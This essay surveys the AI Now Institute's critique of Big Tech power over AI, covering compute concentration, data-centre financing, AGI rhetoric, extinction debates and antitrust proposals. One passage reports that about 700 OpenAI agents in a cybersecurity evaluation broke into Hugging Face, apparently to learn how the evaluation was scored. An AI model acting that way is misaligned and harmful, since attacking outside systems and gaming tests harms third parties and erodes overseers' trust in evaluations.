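# The AI Now Institute and other critics of tech power on who should set AI's direction

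## Who the critics are and where they say AI companies' power comes from

The AI Now Institute is an American policy research organization that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the industry that sells it. Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google for over a decade and led product and engineering teams there, co-founded it in 2017, according to the AI Now Institute's profile *Meredith Whittaker*. She is now president of the encrypted messaging service Signal and remains AI Now's chief advisor. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run the institute as co-executive directors. Myers West came to the subject through doctoral work on the political economy of the technology industry, and the institute's writing has a similar focus on who owns the machines, who rents them and who pays.

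In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, asked several members of the AI Now Institute to advise its chair, Lina Khan, on AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the last month of that work. AI Now has operated independently since mid-2022. It says it takes no money from corporate donors and that foundations pay for its research.

Writers at the AI Now Institute ask who decides what AI gets built, for what purpose and for whose benefit. They find much criticism of AI too narrow because it focuses on whether a particular system is accurate, or fair to the people it judges. The institute argued in 2025 that whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether the unaccountable power of OpenAI, with its links to Microsoft, is good for society. The question of who decides matters only if a few companies really do make these decisions, so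 much of their argument rests on a factual claim about the structure of the market.

The critics focus mostly on "Big Tech", a loose term for Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and mostly on large-scale AI, meaning systems that owe their performance to training with very large amounts of data and computing power. The industry calls computing power "compute", which covers chips, data centers and the cloud services through which companies rent them out. Several of these companies say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it.

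### Data, compute and the barnacles

*AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, April 2023) sets out the central claim that there is no AI without Big Tech.

These critics trace the companies' power first to data. A company that runs a search engine, a social network or a shop collects records of what many people do, and can use them to build consumer products that rivals cannot easily match. Those products bring in more users, who leave more records. The profits pay for acquisitions, and the AI Now Institute observed that large firms had recently been choosing which companies to buy with data in mind. The profits also let these firms expand into health care, education and credit until other businesses depend on them.

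Only a handful of companies own the computing infrastructure needed to train and run large models. Training takes an enormous number of calculations to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running the model afterwards, which the industry calls inference, also costs money because every answer takes computation. The chips are expensive, large data centers cost less per calculation than small ones, and few engineers know how to get the most out of the hardware. In 2023 even Microsoft was rationing server hardware among its own teams so that it had enough to run GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

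Everyone else rents, often from a company that sells a competing product. This is why the AI Now Institute described AI startups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech": they license their servers from the large firms and, as a rule, compete for one of those firms to buy them. The landlord has other levers as well. Microsoft threatened to restrict Bing search data for customers who were developing potential rivals to GPT-4. (AI Now lists a third advantage, the companies' standing as national champions in a race with China.)

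Kak was still using the image in March 2024, when she told the Financial Times that the AI startups Inflection and Mistral were barnacles, a remark the AI Now Institute reprints. Inflection supports her point fairly well, since its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, left to lead Microsoft's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to explain this way, because neither began with a search engine or a social network, yet at the end of 2026 they and Google have the strongest public models. So a company did not need a large store of behavioral data to build a leading model, though such data may help a consumer product. By 2025 AI Now's writers were putting more weight on an explanation that fits the evidence better, which is that power comes from distribution, or owning the office software, phone or search page through which people come across AI.

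### How scale became the standard

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute held by a few corporations, and owed little to fundamental breakthroughs in technique. The AI Now Institute dates the shift to around 2012, when it became apparent that existing algorithms improved a great deal with more data and hardware. The companies with the most of both moved quickly to hire the people who could use them. The field came to treat size as a measure of quality, which favors the companies that can afford the most data and hardware.

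Industry labs also became dominant at the main machine-learning conferences, and academics who wanted to study modern AI came to depend on corporate resources. Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped what scientists worked on and punished some who dissented. She fears that the companies now influence both what AI becomes and what the public can find out about it.

The critics make two claims about scale that are in tension. One is that scale worked and therefore favored the companies that had it. The other, which the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) makes explicit, is that pursuing scale was a choice and AI could have developed differently. If bigger models were the best route available, the concentration of power follows from a technical fact, and a government that dislikes it must share out the compute or accept weaker systems. But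 if companies could have gotten similar results at lower cost, their preference for scale is partly responsible for the concentration.

In January 2025, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model on a par with the leading American ones that had needed far less compute. R1 supports AI Now's argument about choice but counts against the older slogan, because Big Tech had not built it. The AI Now Institute replies that the low figure reported for R1 covered only the final training run, that R1's kind of step-by-step reasoning still improves with more computation per answer, and that DeepSeek is widely thought to have "distilled" R1 from OpenAI's o1, meaning it trained R1 on o1's output. These points weaken R1 as a counterexample, but they don't show that a newcomer cannot get close to the leading companies.

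### What open models leave in place

DeepSeek's R1 was also an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Governments outside the US and China see such models as a way to avoid depending on either country. Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, an interview AI Now published that February, thinks these models benefit from a reputation that belongs to open-source software, an effect she calls "narrative arbitrage." Open-source software came with precise licenses that let people reuse and alter the code, which arguably did spread power. People now assume that AI with the same label has the same virtues.

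Whittaker concedes that a factory can run an open model on its own premises and keep its data confidential, and that a developer can inspect and adapt one. Signal itself uses a small open model, running entirely on the phone, to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them. But Whittaker argues that building a large model and serving it to the public still takes huge amounts of data, labor and infrastructure, and that opening the weights supplies none of these. She says it also doesn't give anyone the distribution networks, or the power to define the tools and standards that everyone else uses.

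The best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese and run some months behind the leading closed ones. Anyone who downloads one avoids the American companies' prices and terms of use, so those companies lose more control than Whittaker acknowledges. Her argument is stronger on how such models are made. US export controls limit the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and the government would have little reason to impose them if compute were not a bottleneck. The AI Now Institute names Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, as the company the controls affect most directly. But Nvidia and the US government control access to these chips, and neither is among the five companies that the 2023 argument was about.

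### Heads I win, tails you lose

In "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose," the chapter on the market in its 2025 report, AI Now asks why companies were spending billions on a technology that, in its opinion, had little demand. It answers that the owners of the cloud had arranged matters so that they would gain whether or not AI succeeded.

The main example is Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. Microsoft supplied cloud computing at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, OpenAI committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and to give Microsoft a share of its future revenue, so part of what Microsoft put in came back as rent. By 2025 the partnership was no longer exclusive, but Microsoft kept a 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue and access to its intellectual property. Outside developers could still reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic made its own deals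 with Google and Amazon. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company and apparent competitor, was deep in debt and depended almost entirely on customers such as Microsoft.

The AI Now Institute argues that the cloud owners win whether or not compute stays scarce. If it does, they benefit because they control the supply. If models become more efficient, the owners can serve each customer at less cost, and cheaper AI attracts so much new use that total demand for computing still rises. Economists call this rise in demand the Jevons paradox. On the day markets reacted to the DeepSeek news, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors seem to have reasoned similarly, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

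An argument that the same companies win in every case has to account for the possibility that demand grows more slowly than capacity, leaving them with specialized buildings that nobody wants to rent. AI Now answers that the companies have shifted much of that risk to others. They lease some of their data centers and can leave. They could use others for ordinary cloud work, though AI Now admits that the newest chip clusters are hard to convert. Utilities have less flexibility. They plan to spend billions on new power plants and lines for customers whose minimum contracts average two years, and if those customers leave, households cover the difference.

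The public is already paying some of the costs. Six rate increases in under two years raised ordinary electricity bills in Georgia by 37 percent, which AI Now attributes to data centers. Indiana exempts data centers from its 7 percent sales tax on energy for up to fifty years. A 1,000-megawatt site with a yearly power bill of $492.6 million would save about $34 million a year, or more than $1.7 billion over fifty years. At least thirty-two states offer similar tax breaks. States may be getting nothing in return. A Microsoft executive who chooses sites told The New York Times that he could not think of a decision that tax incentives had determined.

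### The bailout argument

The companion chapter, "Too Big to Fail," extends this point to the national level. When AI Now published the chapter, seven technology companies made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A collapse in AI would therefore reduce the savings of people who never chose to invest in it, which gives the government a reason to keep the boom going. AI Now compares federal support for the industry to the rescues of banks and carmakers, except that the value of AI to the public is still unproven.

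Kak and Myers West argued in The Wall Street Journal in November 2025 that a slow bailout had begun, and the phrase was still in use in October 2026, when the AI Now Institute announced an interview with Kak on the subject. Myers West (2026) made the argument most fully in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, which she gave to the Senate Banking Committee in June. She told the senators that Big Tech had for years paid for its data centers out of revenue but was now borrowing. The large firms issued $121 billion in new debt in 2025, and Morgan Stanley expected AI-related borrowing worldwide to pass $500 billion in 2026. A growing share comes from private lenders and through special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities whose debts do not appear on the parent company's balance sheet. The state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania have money in a fund that helped finance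 a Meta data center in Louisiana.

Myers West also described circular deals, in which AI companies invest in one another and then buy from one another. Nvidia, for example, agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to deploy Nvidia's systems. If OpenAI's revenue falls short, it cannot honor its contracts, and many of the companies it has contracts with have similar deals with one another. She cited an estimate that a crash could destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth, about $3 trillion more than the financial crisis did.

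Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, called for a federal backstop for AI investment in November 2025, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, backed away from the idea after an outcry. Myers West says the companies are quietly getting one anyway. Her examples include a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft, another $1 billion for AI in the 2025 budget law, and federal land for data centers. The two sums together equal about 0.3 percent of what four companies planned to spend in 2026, and the loan goes to the reactor's owner, not to Microsoft. It is fair to call this support a subsidy, but "bailout" overstates it. The testimony is much stronger on how many people would lose money in a crash without having been asked to take the risk.

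### What the figures show

Recent spending supports AI Now's argument. Myers West told the committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put $130.65 billion into data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year before. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the full year. No startup can pay for that out of its own sales, and it strains the large firms too. Myers West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that Big Tech will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. The rest has to come from lenders and investors, which doesn't fit well with the idea that these firms always win.

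Myers West counts more than $1 trillion in OpenAI commitments to chipmakers and other AI firms, including $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to CoreWeave. OpenAI clearly depends on these companies. But its largest commitment is to Oracle, which is not one of the five companies usually called Big Tech, and a customer that owes $250 billion has some leverage over its supplier. AI Now's own phrase for the newer partnerships, "mutual dependence," describes this better than the barnacle metaphor does.

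The 2025 report is weakest on revenue. "No profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon," the AI Now Institute wrote, citing a $5 billion loss at OpenAI and $5.6 billion burned at Anthropic. But in the same report, it explained how Meta can use generative AI to tune its advertising and raise revenue at minimal extra cost, which would ordinarily count as a profit-making use. By June 2026, Myers West was telling the senators that AI firms' revenues were growing quickly. Even Uber, her example of a disappointed customer, had used up its AI budget for the year in four months, which doesn't suggest weak demand.

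AI companies can still lose money while their sales grow. Myers West told the committee that AI models were still selling at subsidized prices and that, even so, some major customers doubted that the return justified their spending. She cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which nearly 40 percent of companies said AI had cut their costs significantly less than they expected, and an earlier Bain estimate that the industry needs $2 trillion in new revenue by 2030 to fund the current pace of scaling. A technology can have profitable uses and still fail to earn back that much, so this claim is narrower than the one from 2025 and easier to defend.

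Falling costs are the strongest evidence against the idea that Big Tech's power is secure. In 2025 the AI Now Institute itself noted a growing consensus that models were becoming commodities, as efficiency gains lowered costs and more large models competed. This gives a hospital or small company that doesn't need the newest abilities more suppliers to choose from, and it may be able to run an open-weight model on its own machines. But AI Now's reply to DeepSeek still applies to anyone who wants to build the next leading model, because doing so takes more compute than all but a few companies can buy or borrow.

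## How talk of AGI is said to concentrate power

To build at this scale, the large AI companies need money from investors and lenders, and they need governments to approve new power plants and leave their products mostly unregulated. In "The AGI Mythology," a chapter of its June 2025 report, the AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI helps the companies get this money and cooperation.

### A goal that outranks other goals

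The term AGI dates from 1997, when it described a hoped-for general intelligence, unlike the rule-based "expert systems" of the time, which worked only in narrow fields. OpenAI and other companies revived the term in the 2010s, and the AI Now Institute, drawing on the journalist Brian Merchant, says it became central to their marketing. Its meaning varies with the speaker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines a data center full of geniuses who could cure diseases or design new weapons. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly counts AGI as achieved when AI can generate $100 billion in profits. That threshold makes some sense in a contract because both sides can check it, but a company could reach it by selling a lot of office software, without curing any diseases.

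Because AGI is so vague and promises so much, people can use it to justify almost any harm or expense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that humans are not set up to cooperate on climate change. By this reasoning, countries should build more data centers because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. The AI Now Institute replies that this ignores most of what a solution would take, such as political will, agreements between countries, and money to rebuild homes and house refugees. Earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to explain how the fixes would work. AI Now sees the same thinking in the idea that the government will have to be dismantled and rebuilt for the age of AGI.

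The companies also present AGI as inevitable, arguing that if one of them doesn't build it, another will. The AI Now Institute says this gives governments an excuse to do little about the AI that already affects their citizens. It calls the US government the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump, because both administrations used investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to push American firms ahead.

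Investors hear the same promise, and if AGI is always a little way off and more compute is the way to reach it, they always have a reason to pay for the next data center. The money goes mainly to the companies that already control compute, and AI Now expects those companies to hold even more power if AGI ever arrives.

AI Now also thinks that talk of AGI changes whom people treat as experts. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parent groups have fought facial recognition in classrooms. Both have a harder time when the people who build AI, or are merely good at using it, gain authority over fields they don't know. AI Now's example is a paper in *Nature* that reported that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticized the paper for missing systematic errors. Predictions about the end of work have a similar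 effect, since they treat workers as casualties even though workers know a lot about how their own jobs could change. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Kak said that the era of looking to technology executives for answers to social and political questions was over.

The AI Now Institute documents these promises well but has less evidence that they caused the spending or the lack of regulation. Companies also invest because their AI products are selling, and a government may decline to regulate because of lobbying or a general dislike of regulation. Talk of AGI probably contributed to both, but the chapter offers no way to tell how much.

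### The race with China

The AI Now Institute finds a precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars of public money on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program to advance AI in general. Its supporters hoped for new military capabilities and business opportunities, and they feared that Japan would dominate AI. The program failed by its own standards. AI Now stresses that it had no revolutionary science behind it and relied on more computing power and data, much as the industry does today. The comparison works well for the politics, because fear of a foreign rival won public money for a vague goal, but it is a poor guide to the technology, because this time more compute and data did produce much better systems.

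According to AI Now, China has the role today that Japan had then, and the large American companies are the national champions. The argument is roughly that the country that leads in AI will be richer and better armed, and that only a few companies are able to lead, so anything that slows them, such as an antitrust case or a privacy law, weakens the country. This lets a company present its commercial interests as the national interest, and a legislator who wants to regulate it has to explain why the law wouldn't help China.

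A rule need not weaken the country. A privacy law need not slow research, and restraining one company might help its American rivals. The race can also hurt powerful firms. The AI Now Institute blames arms-race thinking for increasingly aggressive US export controls, which restrict what Nvidia can sell. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to a new low of 55 percent by the spring of 2026, and Chinese chipmakers had 41 percent.

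The claim that a lead in AI matters for security has become harder to dismiss. Zvi (2026), in the weekly newsletter issue *AI #197*, reported that three US security bodies had issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the government in urging a rapid move to new encryption. Zvi expects AI to gain abilities that nobody planned for, and thinks some would be especially dangerous if American firms did not have a large lead. If he is right, the companies' talk of a race is not merely self-serving. But a government that relies on a few companies for this kind of security is less free to regulate them, which is what AI Now fears.

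### What AI has done since 2025

"The AGI Mythology" also claims that talk of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models." In support, the AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly five hundred researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. By AI Now's account, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, and 84 percent thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient to achieve it.

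These figures don't fully support AI Now's argument. They are opinions about how to reach AGI, a term the same chapter says nobody has defined, so the respondents may have had different things in mind. A researcher who thought neural networks needed one extra component could have given the same answer as one who thought they were a dead end. The figures also don't measure what the models of the time could do.

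The chapter did criticize the tests that companies used to measure this. It said Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two sets of very hard problems, tested only a narrow ability to answer questions that have definite answers. It also cited scholars, including Emily Bender and Henry Farrell, for the view that AI cannot create and can only compress and remix what people have made.

Since then AI has solved problems that mathematicians had left open for decades. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A computer has checked it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took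 up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which OpenAI denies seeing. The dispute is about credit, so it does little to support the view that AI is shallow. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also relied heavily on AI, released a proof for the harder case with no outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

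The claim that these systems are shallow was wrong about mathematics, or at least went out of date within about a year. The models had no published answer to remix. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and agents can fail thousands of times without doing much harm. A hospital can't test a staffing system that way. AI Now's complaint about reliability also still has some merit. Zvi found OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

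In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Critics of the industry blamed people. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at AI Now, pointed out that companies are responsible when they fail to follow standard cybersecurity protocols, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, similarly called the incident a chain of poor human decisions and urged people to treat AI as engineering instead of mythology. The critics are right about who should answer for the incident, but agents that can jointly attack another company's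 systems are hard to describe as weak, and engineers who underestimate them will build the wrong safeguards.

### If AI is very capable

The political argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, and parts of it get stronger as the products improve. A company that can set 10,000 agents to work on one problem can do things that no university or ministry can, so its choice of problem matters more to everyone else. If its agents can also break into other companies' computers, the public has a stronger reason to want a say than when the main complaint was that chatbots made mistakes.

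Other parts of the critique get weaker. In 2025 the AI Now Institute could object that nobody had explained how AGI would solve hard problems, but Schmidt could now point to some that AI has solved. His argument still fails for climate change, where much of the obstacle is a lack of political will. It is more plausible for scientific problems where the main obstacle is finding an answer, and for those it is more reasonable than it was to accept some drawbacks now for results later.

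AI Now's defense of nurses and other workers mixes an argument about knowledge with one about rights. Nurses know things about patient care that engineers don't, though that advantage could shrink as models improve. Nurses and their patients also have to live with whatever system the hospital installs, which gives them a right to be heard however good the system is. AI Now would do better to base its argument on this right than on the limits of the models.

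The critics' argument that AI is not inevitable also needs qualifying. Several companies in the US and China are building strong models, so a government that stopped one firm would not stop capable AI from arriving. The government could still decide whether its schools, hospitals and police use it.

### Whether warnings of extinction help the industry

Many people inside and outside AI companies think AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. The AI Now Institute treats this fear as the counterpart to the promise of AGI, because both portray flawed systems as all-powerful. It argues that the warnings lead more people to see the technology as powerful and adopt it, reinforce the idea that the US must keep dangerous tools away from China, and reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing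 down. It adds that the people most vocal about these fears have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along.

Others accuse the companies of worse motives. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, said on Democracy Now! that claims about extinction are overblown and that the real result is regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). She thinks company leaders want to police themselves to escape liability under existing laws. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are burning through money. A Chinese essay, 虎嗅网's *AI会杀死我们吗，为什么最懂的人现在最害怕？* (2026), points to cybersecurity, where the companies whose AI creates new threats also sell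 the defenses.

The charge of bad faith is not convincing. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) shows that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Many people with no company to promote share the worry. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Critics who cite one survey of researchers against AGI can't easily dismiss this one about extinction, though both record opinions and neither settles the matter.

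Some of those who warn about AI have also lost money by doing so. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reprints Coxon's statement that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt." Even Karpf, a critic of the companies, grants in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the insiders mean what they say, though he doesn't think their sincerity is a reason to believe them.

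Alexander's evidence weakens AI Now's own argument much less, because that argument is about the effects of the warnings and doesn't depend on why people give them. Amodei's history fits the argument fairly well, since he feared superintelligence in 2013 and now runs one of the companies closest to building it.

But the warnings have other effects, some of which the industry has spent money to resist. Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict AI regulation, pledged $10 million to defeat Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the pledge to his support for AI safety. The industry is not united, since Anthropic funded him. Still, if talk of extinction only helped companies, they would have little reason to campaign against people who act on it.

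A warning can be useful to a company and still be true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that executives who call for a slowdown may be serving themselves, but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. An insurance company profits when people worry about fire, but its profit isn't evidence about whether a house's wiring is safe. People have to judge the warnings by what the systems do, and the Hugging Face attack is better evidence of that than anyone's motives.

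### Uneasy allies

Whittaker's record shows that the two camps have moved only partway toward each other. She mocked an earlier public statement on extinction as tech leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction experts warn*. Yet she signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, also lists her as an endorser in its *Statement of shared principles on AI*.

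Whittaker signed the declaration as president of the Signal Foundation, and AI Now is not on the list of organizations. Her signature doesn't show that she now expects superintelligence, because the declaration also opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts and regulatory capture, and calls for democratic support before AI transforms work and society. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can agree to ban it without giving anything up, and gains allies on these other issues. The other signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe.

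AI Now's staff have distanced themselves from the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In November 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took part in a WIRED article on AI dangers. The AI Now Institute says she separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to the established field of risk assessment, which has its own standards and methods. It is reasonable to expect anyone who estimates the probability of extinction to meet those standards, but a rigorous assessor would also want evidence before ruling the danger out.

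People who worry mainly about extinction have their own doubts about the alliance. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called their concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Its example was a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data center construction until Congress passed laws on AI safety, shared wealth and electricity prices. Sanders spoke about existential risk at length when he announced it. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and power bills. Environmental and labor groups have more members and stronger lobbies, so Transformer expects them to win when the coalition's aims conflict. Even so, it thinks populism may be the only way for existential risk to get any attention.

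A former campaign manager for Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, is more hopeful. Writing under a pseudonym on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about extinction, themayadecline (2026) argues in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* that AI safety is fundamentally a fight against corporate power. Any rule that meaningfully lowers existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would also lower the companies' profits, so safety advocates shouldn't count on OpenAI or Anthropic as allies. Laws against other harms, such as AI that denies people health benefits, would cut into the same profits. Safety advocates and the people fighting those harms therefore share an opponent, though not always the same priorities. Representative Greg Casar has tried to appeal to both groups. Wright (2026), in *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?*, reports that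 Casar named "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction" as the most pressing risks.

In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) says people who really expect catastrophe should be willing to give up other things they want, as a cancer patient accepts the damage from chemotherapy. But it isn't obvious what they should give up. In *The flood*, Leicht describes a draft federal bill that offered real safety gains in exchange for preemption, which would override many state laws on AI development and which the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft as industry capture, and one of them ran advertisements that attacked preemption without mentioning the safety provisions. An AI Now supporter could welcome that response as solidarity, but someone who thinks extinction is likely this decade might reasonably have taken the deal.

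## Antitrust, data rules and the burden of proof

The laws AI Now proposes would mostly reduce tech companies' power, however dangerous AI turns out to be. In its 2023 and 2025 reports, it recommends restricting the data that companies collect, limiting what they may own, and making them prove that a product works safely before they sell it.

### Data rules as AI policy

Data minimization is a rule that a company may collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. People usually discuss it as a privacy issue. The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that it is also AI policy, because AI consists of data, models and computing power, so a law that restricts data also restricts AI. Such a law would reduce the large companies' data advantage and prevent anyone from building certain kinds of systems.

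In July 2024 testimony, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), Kak explained how limits on data would work. A limit on collection makes a company justify gathering the data. A limit on purpose stops it from using data gathered for one service for something else, such as training a model. A limit on retention makes it delete data it no longer needs. These limits apply whether or not the user clicked "agree", which matters to Kak because few people can judge what a company might do with their data years later.

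Her main example was Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes continuous screenshots of a person's computer activity. A security researcher soon found that malware could easily steal the record. Kak said a strong data minimization law would have discouraged Microsoft from developing Recall. That is doubtful, because Recall stores its screenshots on the user's machine, and a rule about what Microsoft collects might not cover them. Her other examples are better. Meta told its European users that it would train AI on their public posts, but it didn't tell its American users, who had no such law to protect them. The Federal Trade Commission penalized Amazon for keeping recordings of children's voices, and rejected the excuse that the recordings would improve its Alexa assistant.

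Privacy law has already stopped an AI product at least once, when Italy's privacy regulator banned ChatGPT in March 2023. The ban lasted about a month, until OpenAI explained its use of data more fully and let people object to it, but the model stayed essentially the same.

Senator Ted Cruz objected at the hearing that bills like the American Privacy Rights Act, which Congress did not pass, benefit giant companies at the expense of small ones. Kak called this sort of claim "disingenuous" in her written answers. She pointed out that that bill and an earlier one set lighter duties for small firms.

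A stronger objection than the cost of compliance is that a law limiting only new data collection would protect the companies AI Now wants to weaken. A company with twenty years of records would lose little, while a newcomer could never catch up. Limits on what data is used for and how long it is kept do more, because they can apply to data a company already holds. In 2025 the AI Now Institute also wanted regulators to make companies delete any model trained on unlawfully obtained data, as the FTC did with the photo app Everalbum and the children's weight-loss app Kurbo. Both were far smaller than Google, and deleting a leading model would be a much bigger step.

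Even a strict data minimization law might do little to change who builds the best models, because those models learn largely from public text and code. Kak told the senators that good data is scarce and that private collections would become more valuable as websites such as Reddit began to charge for access. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the hearing, cited a projection that companies could run out of new high-quality public data as early as 2026. Yet at the end of 2026, Google and Meta have not pulled ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, which started without private collections. Data minimization looks more useful against targeted advertising and personalized prices than against concentration among the leading AI developers.

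### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Some privacy measures strengthen the company that proposes them. Third-party cookies are small files that let outside advertising companies follow a person from one website to another. Google planned to remove them from its Chrome browser and offer advertisers a set of tools called Privacy Sandbox. With one of these tools, the browser would work out a user's interests and give advertisers only broad categories. Rival advertising companies would have lost a main source of data, while Google could still see what people did on Search and YouTube. The AI Now Institute warned that the plan would reduce people's privacy and leave Google with fewer competitors.

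Britain's competition regulator, working with the country's privacy regulator, obtained binding commitments from Google in 2022 on how it would develop the tools meant to replace third-party cookies in Chrome. Google kept postponing the removal of the cookies, abandoned the plan in 2024, and retired most of the tools in October 2025. The regulators had considered privacy and competition together, as AI Now recommends, and Google did not gain the advantage that removing the cookies could have given it. But advertisers can still use third-party cookies in Chrome, so users did not get the privacy they would have gained from the removal.

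Kak's version of data minimization would avoid this trade-off. In her written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, she said the rules should cover what a company learns from its own users as well as what outsiders collect. Google would then face the same limits as its rivals. The rules would also apply to the advertising business that pays for much of Google's AI, so Google would have a strong reason to fight them.

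### Mergers, clouds and models

When regulators review a merger, they mostly ask whether it would raise prices or leave customers with too few sellers. AI Now wants them to also ask what data the buyer would gain, and to step in before any harm occurs. For example, a company that buys a chain of clinics may get health records that no rival can match, even if the clinics don't compete with it.

The AI Now Institute added in 2025 that many AI deals escape review. OpenAI's purchase of Rockset and Nvidia's purchases of Deci and OctoAI were too small to require advance reporting. A large firm can also hire away a startup's staff or gain influence over it by providing cloud credit. If regulators could stop such deals, more startups might have to build their own businesses instead of planning to sell to a large firm.

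AI Now also wanted Congress to pass all the technology antitrust bills from the 117th Congress (2021–2022). One bill would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products. Another would have presumed that many of their acquisitions were illegal and made the buyer prove otherwise. A third would have barred them from owning a business that gave them a conflict of interest with the companies using their platform. Congress passed only two modest measures, which raised the fees for large mergers and made it easier for states to keep their antitrust cases in the courts they chose. Legislators wrote the bills before ChatGPT, with app stores, online shops and search engines in mind, so it isn't clear how well the bills would have worked on AI models.

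The boldest proposal is structural separation, which bars a company from owning businesses at two levels of a market. AI Now would keep cloud companies out of the market for large AI models and make Big Tech firms spin off their clouds as independent companies. This targets the power that comes from owning compute. A cloud company without its own model has no reason to treat one AI developer worse than another, and no chatbot to subsidize with its profits from renting servers.

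AI Now would also ban cloud companies from investing in or partnering with competing AI companies, and ban chip designers from investing in AI developers. These bans would cut off much of the money that independent developers depend on. Anthropic has relied on Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has relied on Microsoft and, more recently, Nvidia. Few other investors could replace them, so the bans would probably reduce spending on very large models and perhaps the number of companies building them. AI Now might welcome that, since it thinks the pursuit of scale was a mistake. But a smaller industry is not necessarily more competitive, and increasing competition is AI Now's main argument for separation.

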